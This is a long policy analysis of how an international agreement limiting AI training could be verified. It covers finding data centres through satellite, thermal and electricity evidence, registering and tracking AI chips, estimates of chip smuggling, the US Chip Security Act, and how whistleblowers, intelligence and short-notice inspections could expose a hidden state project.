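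The map has grown quickly, but it covered only an estimated 15% of global capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* page still listed only 75 sites in early August 2026. A government with its own satellites and intelligence service could presumably do better than a small organisation that relies mainly on public sources.

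The 54% missing from the map is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States. Epoch acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. The project is good evidence that outsiders can measure a site once they know where it is. It provides little evidence that they could find a secret one, since most of the mapped sites belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits or attracted local reporters.

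### What images revealed at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group with long experience of tracking nuclear sites, compared satellite images with companies' statements about two data centres. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, which supports the claim.

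Khazna's next announcement was less accurate. On 21 April 2025 it said the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows bare ground where the eastern part of the building would stand, and the steel frame did not near completion until August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna's schedule also slipped. In October 2024 it expected to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was promising a first phase in December 2026.

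The earliest image of Ajman, taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, is more relevant to a search for secret sites. It showed two fenced construction yards, but nothing that identified them as the start of a data centre. The Federation concludes that ordinary satellite images are well suited to tracking construction but poorly suited to finding data centres without prior leads.

At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the analysts identified three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two. In the image, the third was about the same size as one of those two, which had a capacity of about 150 MW, so the analysts estimated 150 MW for it too. This agreed with the utility's later plans. Counting the cooling equipment gave a much less precise estimate for the whole site, 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

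Images also showed that xAI had broken the rules in Memphis. It had permits for 15 gas turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Inspectors could use the same method to check limits on anything that stands outdoors. But the photographs of the 35 turbines were taken from an aeroplane, and a foreign government would need permission to fly one over the site.

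### How small a site can analysts find?

Koopmanschap and Barten assessed three ways of finding data centres of four sizes. The ratings in the table assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Concealment makes every method less reliable, even for the largest sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Satellite images | Images from aircraft | Power records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
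| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Work | Work | Work in part |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Fail | Work in part | Work in part |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The steep drop below 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a change in cooling. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs them, or similarly large equipment, but fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. A row of tall towers beside such a small building is unusual. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

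It is not unique, though, because the United States has millions of smaller commercial buildings, and 3% of them is at least tens of thousands. Analysts would still have to distinguish the data centre's large ground-level arrays of towers from the smaller units on office roofs. Amazon's standard design is another problem for the 10 MW figure, because it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside. Epoch recognised those buildings in Mississippi by their shape, which works only for designs that analysts have seen before. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in the same space.

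A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes also found at supermarkets and medium-sized offices. A site with 100 is a single container with the same kind of cooling units as 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and capture details a few centimetres across, but a site this small has no distinctive features to photograph.

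The claim that satellites can identify data centres above 10 MW rests on a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so we can't tell whether the true limit is 4, 8 or 10 MW.

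Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites Clymer tested, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If there were 30, a classifier that misses one site in ten would have about a 4% chance of finding them all. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that one study is enough to show that detection at 10 MW is possible, but not that smaller sites escape detection. More effort or better satellites might find some of the smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already have unpublished methods.

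Better chips will add to the effect of algorithmic progress, because the same limit in megawatts will allow more computing each year. At the ratio Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, a site drawing 10 MW could hold roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. It could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks.

### What heat sensors add

Thermal satellites measure the infrared light that warm surfaces give off, so they can show whether the equipment is running. Resolution has been their main weakness. Landsat-8, an American government satellite, has thermal pixels 100 metres wide, so a 2,000-square-metre building would fill a fifth of one. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. At that resolution, the same building would cover about 160 pixels and a 12-metre container two or three.

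A sharp thermal image can show which chillers and substations are working. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) offers such images to investors who want to know when a site actually opens. SynMax, another monitoring company, reported on a 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, that was supposed to have started up in October 2025. Drone photographs from March 2026 show its cooling equipment fully installed, which would suggest that the building was operating, but SynMax found in its thermal review that it was not.

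Inspectors could use thermal images to check that a closed site stays closed. A large data centre whose chillers remain cold is not training anything, but a warm one is harder to interpret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that data centres may stand out because they stay at nearly the same temperature all day, while other buildings warm up and cool down with the sun and working hours. Seeing that pattern takes several images a day, and the many factories that run around the clock may show it too.

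Satellites observe a site only intermittently. Landsat-8 passes over a place once every 16 days, so it would have one or two chances to observe a 29-day training run, and clouds could block the view each time. Infrared cameras cannot see the ground through thick cloud, although SatVu advertises monitoring at all hours and in any weather. Each SatVu image covers 16 square kilometres, so covering China once would take about 600,000 of them. High-resolution thermal images are therefore more useful for examining a suspected site than for searching a country.

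### What electricity records add

A data centre draws a large and fairly steady amount of power, whereas an office or a shop uses much less at night than during the day. A utility could search its customers' records for this pattern. These records complement images because a data centre's electricity use might be unusual even if its building looks ordinary.

Many other customers draw steady power. At 10 MW, they include aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large university campuses. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, because they too are full of computers that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. At 1 MW, a data centre's power use resembles that of a hospital, a cold store or a supermarket with many refrigerators, and at 0.1 MW it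 resembles that of millions of ordinary businesses.

The number of other data centres also grows steeply as the size falls. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 MW and as many as 30,000 were above 0.1 MW. They gave the first range only a 70% chance of containing the true number, and thought it was probably too low because their data lacked many corporate and Chinese sites.

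Their estimate for the largest sites relies heavily on judgement. They found 67 data centres above 100 MW belonging to the big American cloud companies, assumed China had about half as many, and arrived at a total of roughly 100. They then checked this against the world's total data-centre power use and concluded there were probably fewer than 225. These figures date from 2023. The AI sites on Epoch's map now average nearly 160 MW, so the true numbers are almost certainly higher.

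Foreign inspectors would need the host country's help to read utility records, and a cheating government could alter them. The records would also miss some sites that generate their own electricity and make others look smaller than they are. Cleanview has used air-quality permits and satellite images to identify 59 American data-centre projects with on-site generation. Gas turbines are visible from above, as in Memphis, but a small site running on a few generators would give analysts much less to see.

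### What the chips are doing

Heat and power use don't show whether chips are training a model, answering customers' requests or mining cryptocurrency. SatVu's example thermal image shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, whose warm substations and cooling equipment could equally belong to an AI data centre. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and think it may be hard to tell data centres from other industrial buildings by satellite.

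Images also do not reliably show who is using a site. Epoch's entry for Omaha lists Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as "speculative". Cloud companies rent chips to AI developers under contracts that are often secret, and one customer can replace another without any work on the building.

Outside evidence can set an upper limit on how much training a site could do. The estimate of 200 to 500 MW for Memphis corresponds to roughly 200,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the site could perform between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Both figures are far above a ban set at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, so the uncertainty in the estimate hardly matters. Inspectors would know that the site could break the rule, but they would need access to find out whether it had.

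Satellites are better suited to checking a limit on cluster size than a limit on training runs. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose bans on large clusters that correspond to sites of about 10 and 100 MW, respectively. Analysts have a fair chance of finding such sites if nobody hides them. A larger site would not necessarily be a violation, since it might contain several separate clusters, and only someone inside could check how the machines are connected.

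### Why false alarms matter

A search for secret sites has to examine many innocent buildings, so even an accurate method will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has ten hidden AI sites among 30,000 facilities, and a check flags 95% of the hidden sites and 1% of the innocent facilities. The check will find nine or ten of the hidden sites, but it will also flag about 300 innocent facilities. Only about 3% of the flagged facilities will be hidden AI sites.

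Inspectors could not visit every site on the list. At seven visits a year, the number the United States wanted in 1963, they would need 44 years. The host could also reasonably object to 300 accusations that turned out to be wrong.

A second check can make the list much shorter if its errors are independent of the first check's. The table shows the results if analysts apply an equally accurate second check to every facility that the first one flagged.

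| | In the country | Flagged by the first check | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI sites | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Innocent facilities | 29,990 | 300 | 3 |
| Hidden sites as a share of the total | 0.03% | 3% | 75% |

Flagging only sites that fail both checks slightly raises the chance of missing a hidden one, but inspectors could visit the remaining twelve facilities in less than two years at the same rate. Baker and colleagues similarly expect satellite and infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

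Declarations would also reduce false alarms. If the owners of 29,000 of the innocent facilities had registered them and let inspectors confirm what they were, analysts would have to search only about 1,000 others, and the first check would raise about ten false alarms instead of 300. Without such a register, small sites are much harder to find. The 30,000 facilities in the example match the upper estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW, but a hidden site of that size could be in almost any commercial building. Checking a million buildings with a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and no known method comes close to detecting 95% of sites that small.

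A second check also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A cryptocurrency mine has large cooling units and draws steady power, so both satellite analysts and a utility could mistake it for an AI site. If 30 of the 300 false alarms were such mines, the second check would flag all 30, along with about three other innocent facilities. Only about one in five of the remaining suspects would then be a hidden AI site, instead of three in four. Sales records for AI chips would be a better second check in these cases, because Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that cannot train AI models.

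## Could inspectors count chips instead of looking for buildings?

A chip is easier to track than a building if tracking starts at the factory, and very few factories make the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend relying mainly on chip tracking, with searches for secret data centres as a supplement. They reason that chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would limit, that secret sites may be hard to find, and that developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, seven call for a register of chip locations and six for tracking production, but only three include inspections at chip factories.

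### Where AI chips come from

A chip factory prints circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. It prints the finest patterns with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A packaging plant then joins each logic chip, which does the calculating, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Koopmanschap and Barten name five companies that dominate these stages. The last column of the table lists suggestions for what inspectors could count at each one.

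| Stage | Companies | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) makes all of them | Machines delivered, and where they stand |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC (Taiwan) makes almost all of them | Wafers started and finished |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Memory stacks shipped |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale or quality | Finished chips and rejects |

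Inspectors could check these counts against one another. Nvidia's B200 chip carries eight memory stacks, so eight million stacks should yield about a million B200s, minus rejects. A packaging plant that hid 5% of those chips would have to account for 400,000 stacks. Because the memory comes from other companies, the plant would need their help to falsify the figures.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitoring production is feasible today and that, if monitoring failed, governments could halt production at this handful of plants. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. That becomes less certain as training needs less computation and simpler chips become good enough to break the limits. Even then, they expect a secret factory to be easier to find than the small data centres that would use its chips.

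China is the main exception to this concentration. The United States put the Chinese company Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019 and has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Huawei has turned to Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

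China's output is still small by world standards. By Epoch's figures, Chinese customers had about 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. About 400,000 of these came from Nvidia's official sales, and roughly 700,000 came from Huawei and the American company AMD. Those 700,000 are 3.5% of the world's stock, but they would fill 70 clusters of 10,000. A register that covered only TSMC and its suppliers would therefore miss enough chips to matter, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

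### Following a chip from factory to scrap

To set up a register, each state would first declare the type, serial number and location of the AI chips on its territory. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. Scher and Thiergart note that this needs no new technology and could start immediately. Inspectors could also compare the declarations with the manufacturers' sales records, which would show whether a state had left out a large purchase.

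New chips would enter the register at the packaging plant. Inspectors would record each chip's serial number and account for every reject, since a plant could otherwise report good chips as faulty and sell them secretly. Each chip would also need an electronic identity stored inside it, because anyone can move a printed label to something else.

The journey from the factory to the data centre is harder to monitor. Nvidia often delivers chips to companies that assemble servers, which then pass them on to the final owner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Of these, 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The other four to eight million were in warehouses, in lorries or at assembly plants. To keep track of them, both the sender and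 the receiver would have to report every transfer, so that inspectors could quickly notice a missing shipment.

In a recent case, American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server assembler, of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that sent most of them on to China. According to the indictment, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many machines. The charges have not been proved, but the case suggests that the register's staff could check, before approving a transfer, whether the buyer has a building with enough electricity for the chips.

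After installation, inspectors would return to confirm that the chips were still there. These visits would help only if the inspectors checked for the right thing. A broker known as William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 Nvidia chips for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the equipment, to make sure it was properly installed. Epoch AI counts these chips among those smuggled to China.

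Owners would also report chips that had broken or become obsolete. If just 1% of 20 million chips failed each year, owners would report 200,000 as scrap, and a cheat could include working chips in that total. Inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed, or at least collect the remains.

### Do the books balance?

Nuclear inspectors use a similar system of accounts. At each stocktake, they compare what a plant should contain with what it does contain:

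material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, even when nobody has diverted any plutonium. Operators handle plutonium as liquids and powders, some of it sticks to the pipes, and every measurement is slightly off. Inspectors therefore calculate how large a difference measurement errors alone could produce, and investigate anything larger. Suppose a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium between stocktakes, and the errors add up to 1% of that. The uncertainty is then 8 kg, which is the amount the IAEA assumes a bomb would need.

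Chips are separate objects, so inspectors can count them exactly. They are more like the fuel assemblies of a nuclear power station, which inspectors identify by serial number, than like plutonium in a tank. If a chip register doesn't balance, someone has lost a chip, moved it or made a mistake in the records.

The number of chips a company imports doesn't always match the number found at its sites. Megaspeed, a cloud company from Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The count doesn't establish where the other 50,000 went, more than a third of the imports, and Epoch says it is possible that none reached China.

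Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips at short notice, rather than check every chip. The table shows how many they would have to pick from a register of 20 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. It covers missing clusters that could finish a training run of 10^26, 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

| Chips missing from their recorded sites | Share of the register | Random checks needed |
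|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 |

The checks for the two larger sizes look manageable because inspectors can check many chips in one visit. But a single missing chip might be a clerical error, so inspectors would need to investigate further before accusing anyone.

Random checks cannot find a chip that was never on the register. If a register left out 1% of 20 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000. The register would have to be more than 99.95% complete to leave out fewer than 10,000.

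A chip count has to be more accurate as the industry grows. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth that year. That would bring the stock to about 60 million H100-equivalents, and a count that missed 1% of it would miss 600,000.

### Who owns the chips already sold?

No public register of AI chips exists, but Epoch AI has estimated who owns them. By its figures, seven American companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses them to measure computing capacity, so one of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3 units. A register would have to record both the number of chips and their computing capacity, because inspectors count physical chips while an agreement limits computation.

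| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese customers, without smuggled chips | 1.12 | 6% |
| All others | 3.36 | 17% |

This concentration would help inspectors, who could cover most of the world's stock by dealing with a few large companies. The five biggest owners have also increased their share, which Epoch AI put at 63% in early 2024.

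Epoch AI estimated these figures from financial data rather than by tracing individual chips. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and Epoch divides that share among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending reports. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of the revenue to Microsoft and 13% to Meta. These estimates are accurate enough to show who has the most computing power, but an error of one percentage point in a company's share could leave more chips unaccounted for than a violator needs.

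The figures also don't show where the chips are or who uses them. In late 2025, Epoch could name the owners of 78% of the world's AI computing power, but its map of data centres covered only about 15%. The company using the chips may not be the one that owns them. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus site.

The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the last row of the table are the hardest to trace. Epoch thinks that dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of them. Others belong to government-promoted projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore, and Tesla says it has 120,000. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million with no known owner. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A single cluster that size would be hard to hide from satellites, but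 the chips would be much harder to find if they were spread across a hundred buildings.

### How many chips have smugglers moved to China?

Since October 2022 the United States has banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Epoch AI estimates that they had moved about 466,000 chips to China by the end of 2025. That is equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The estimate gives an idea of how many chips can disappear when a government restricts sales but keeps no register.

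The middle figure is about 3% of the world's stock, three times what the 99% complete register in the example would miss. It is also roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press reports said had left the legal supply chain, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. Under its middle assumption, that investigators detect a quarter of smuggling, the estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

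Epoch based its other estimate on the black market inside China. It multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for chips bought without a dealer. For example, if 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips a year, they would sell 120,000. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, so the total would be about 146,000 a year. Using a wide range of values for each number, Epoch estimated a total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on indictments and reports.

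The estimate is uncertain even though two methods agree on it. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged 282,000, and neither case has been proved. The assumption that investigators detect a quarter of smuggling draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. An earlier estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the newsletter ChinaTalk is not independent support, because it built on a study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that Epoch also used for its model of the black market. The evidence shows that smuggling runs to hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, but not whether the total is closer to 300,000 or a million.

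Losses to smuggling could be smaller or larger under an international agreement. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only have to avoid the authorities until they reach the border. If China joined an agreement, it would have to act against dealers who sell smuggled chips. But a government that wanted to cheat could organise the smuggling, with far more money and better cover than a private broker.

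### Why new chips are easier to track than old ones

New AI chips come from a few known plants, so inspectors can record them before anyone can hide them. Chips already sold have passed through assemblers, cloud companies, brokers and sometimes smugglers, and nobody has a complete record of where they went. Their owners would have to report them, and those with something to hide are the least likely to do so.

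Registering chips early would make a large difference because the stock is growing rapidly. It tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year were less than a year old. If governments had begun to register new chips in January 2025, they would now have factory records for that two thirds. They could still start a register before they agree on any limit on training, since a register doesn't commit them to one.

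Old chips would become a smaller share of the total each year, but hidden ones would still work, and algorithmic progress would let their owner do more with them. Verification therefore requires both a register of new chips and a search for old ones.

### Checking a chip's location by timing

Inspectors could check some locations without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, and in the glass fibres that carry internet traffic signals cover only about 200 km per millisecond. This sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

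greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later. The chip must be within about 500 km, so it could be in Malaysia, where Megaspeed has data centres. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Delays can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but never closer. Inspectors can narrow down the area by using several servers in different places.

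The weak point is the private key, because someone who extracted it could copy it to an ordinary computer near the server. That computer would then answer in the chip's place while the chip was in another country. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, and think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on the method. They suggest building the feature into new chips or adding a second processor alongside existing ones.

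Timing also gives only a general location, which protects the owner's privacy but limits what inspectors learn. They could tell that a chip had left Malaysia, but not that it had moved from a monitored site to a secret one nearby. A chip that stops responding might be broken, disconnected or stolen, so someone would have to check in person.

### What American law would require

The United States is close to requiring some of this for exported chips, to stop smuggling. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would have required that, within a year of the law's passage, exported chips have a mechanism for verifying their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's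 *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The March version would let the Commerce Department choose between a technical mechanism and "periodic on-site audits", as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for the auditors or move chips before they arrived. The objection is sound because the random checks described above work only if the owner can't predict them.

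In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements for location checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it will make certain overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are.

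The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, warns that location features could give hackers a new way into the chips, and Chinese regulators have raised similar fears about backdoors. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks can protect privacy and would let the United States export more chips safely.

In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text, released on 8 December, requires businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

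Such a law would give governments practical experience with tracking chips, but it would not create the register that a treaty needs. The August 2025 and March 2026 versions cover chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. They leave out chips that stay in the United States, which China would surely want to count, and Huawei's chips, which the United States would want to count. The records would also go to the American government, and other states would have no way to check them.

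## Could a hidden project still escape notice?

A state could sign an agreement, declare most of its data centres and hide one. It would know which methods inspectors use and could plan around them. Sceptics think a careful state would avoid detection. Supporters of an agreement think any project large enough to matter would be detected, if not by satellite then through its staff, spending or communications.

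### Why a careful state might succeed

Before the agreement takes effect, a state could put some of its chips into storage. If it then left them out of its first declaration, random checks would not reach them. It could disguise the building that houses them or divide the work among many small sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can be fully confident of finding a site that a state actively hides, even one with 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Both figures are far more than a violator would need to break MIRI's proposed ban. They still expect a site with 100,000 to be difficult to hide. They warn that their estimate is very uncertain because there has been little research on concealment.

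In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) also considers secret data centres the hardest problem, although he works at MIRI and favours a halt. Even a tiny one could do useful research. Scher cites Barnett, who found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas, which would make it easier to find.

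### What a hidden project would leave behind

MIRI's governance team replies that a large project has several needs, each of which leaves a different kind of evidence. The table lists the main ones and the most likely reason investigators would miss each.

| What the project needs | Possible evidence | Why investigators might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Gaps between sales records and declarations | The state set the chips aside before anyone kept a register |
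| A building with power and cooling | Construction, heat, electricity use | The building is small or looks like something else |
| Money | Payments for chips, parts and staff | The state pays from a secret budget |
| Experts | Researchers who leave known jobs or drop out of sight | AI systems do much of the research |
| Secret orders | Messages, meetings, guards | Few people know, and they communicate in person |

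*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, argues that a hidden project should advance more slowly than the declared ones because it would have far fewer chips. In the scenario's recommended plan, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's writers, estimates in *Plan A* that with a tenth of the computing power, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself would last about six times as long, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 3.5 and 8. Larsen acknowledges that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and still has "substantial uncertainty".

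### People who might talk

Everyone who knows about a secret project could report it. Suppose it has 100 insiders and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 500 insiders it is 99%, and with 20 it is 18%. A state that chose loyal staff and watched them closely might reduce each person's chance to 0.1%, and 500 insiders would then give only a 39% chance of a report. Nobody has measured these rates, but the example shows that the number of insiders matters about as much as their loyalty.

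Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. To encourage reports, he suggests secure, anonymous channels, large rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. World leaders could also declare publicly that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders. In 1973 the head of the CIA similarly ordered all employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter.

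Inspectors could interview researchers and officials instead of waiting for them to come forward, as inspectors at chemical plants are already allowed to do. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a witness is unlikely to expose a state project in front of an official from that state. He also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project or as buyers of chips. These would work better against private groups than against a government that recruits from its own laboratories.

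Lie detectors would add little for now. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would use a suspicious result only as a reason to investigate further.

There are few enough experts for investigators to keep track of many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture, but Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure for frontier AI development. If several well-known researchers left their jobs and nobody could say where they had gone, investigators would have good reason to look for them.

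Publications can provide a similar clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The IAEA now routinely reads scientific literature for signs of secret nuclear work. Such a silence would reveal less under a ban on AI research, because law-abiding researchers would stop publishing too.

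All these methods depend on the project needing people. AI companies are automating the work of their own engineers and researchers, and Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need mainly chips, plus a few people to run and guard the site. In the example above, reducing the staff from 500 to 20 cuts the chance of a report from 99% to 18%.

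### Money and intercepted messages

A hidden project using 10,000 H100 chips would need about $500 million of hardware, and one using 100,000 would need about $5 billion. These estimates use the prices in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which puts an H100 at $25,000 and roughly doubles that to cover servers and networking. Investigators could look for purchases of chips, cooling equipment and other parts, and for companies that rent chips or hire specialists without an obvious reason.

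Rahman thinks tracking spending works very well against private companies in market economies, which leave records with banks, suppliers and tax authorities. But a large state could hide $500 million in its military budget. It might also have bought the chips openly before the agreement, in which case the payments would look legitimate and only the missing hardware would be suspicious.

Intelligence services can also intercept communications, recruit informants and break into computer networks. Their targets would include known AI developers and organisations that nobody yet suspects, though the latter are much harder to identify. Scher notes that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because only the chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint. American–Soviet arms treaties since the 1970s have forbidden each side from interfering with the other's national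 technical means of verification, and an AI agreement could include the same rule.

A government that learns of a site through intelligence may also refuse to reveal its source, because doing so could expose an informant or show the other side which messages it can read. Other governments then have to trust the accusation or find evidence that everyone can examine.

### Inspections at short notice

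A challenge inspection can turn a secret tip into evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever requested one, as Scher points out, so there is no record of how well they work against a state with something to hide. Scher also proposes international search warrants for buildings, files and computers, which a judge could approve if the host country had consented to that judge's appointment. Negotiators would have to decide who should be able to order an inspection.

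Rahman offers another precedent in the American–Russian nuclear inspections under the New START treaty, which took place 18 times a year. Inspectors visited sites that the two countries had already listed under the treaty. The inspections show that rivals can accept frequent visits, but not that either would let inspectors into an undeclared building.

Inspection speed matters because a data-centre operator can stop a job and delete files within minutes, but the hardware is much harder to remove. Inspectors who arrived a day or two later would probably still find thousands of chips, or empty racks with far more power and cooling than the building supposedly needed. If every large cluster had to be registered, the chips alone would be enough to prove a violation, whatever they had been used for. If the agreement limited only training runs, inspectors would also have to show that the chips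 had been used to train a model.

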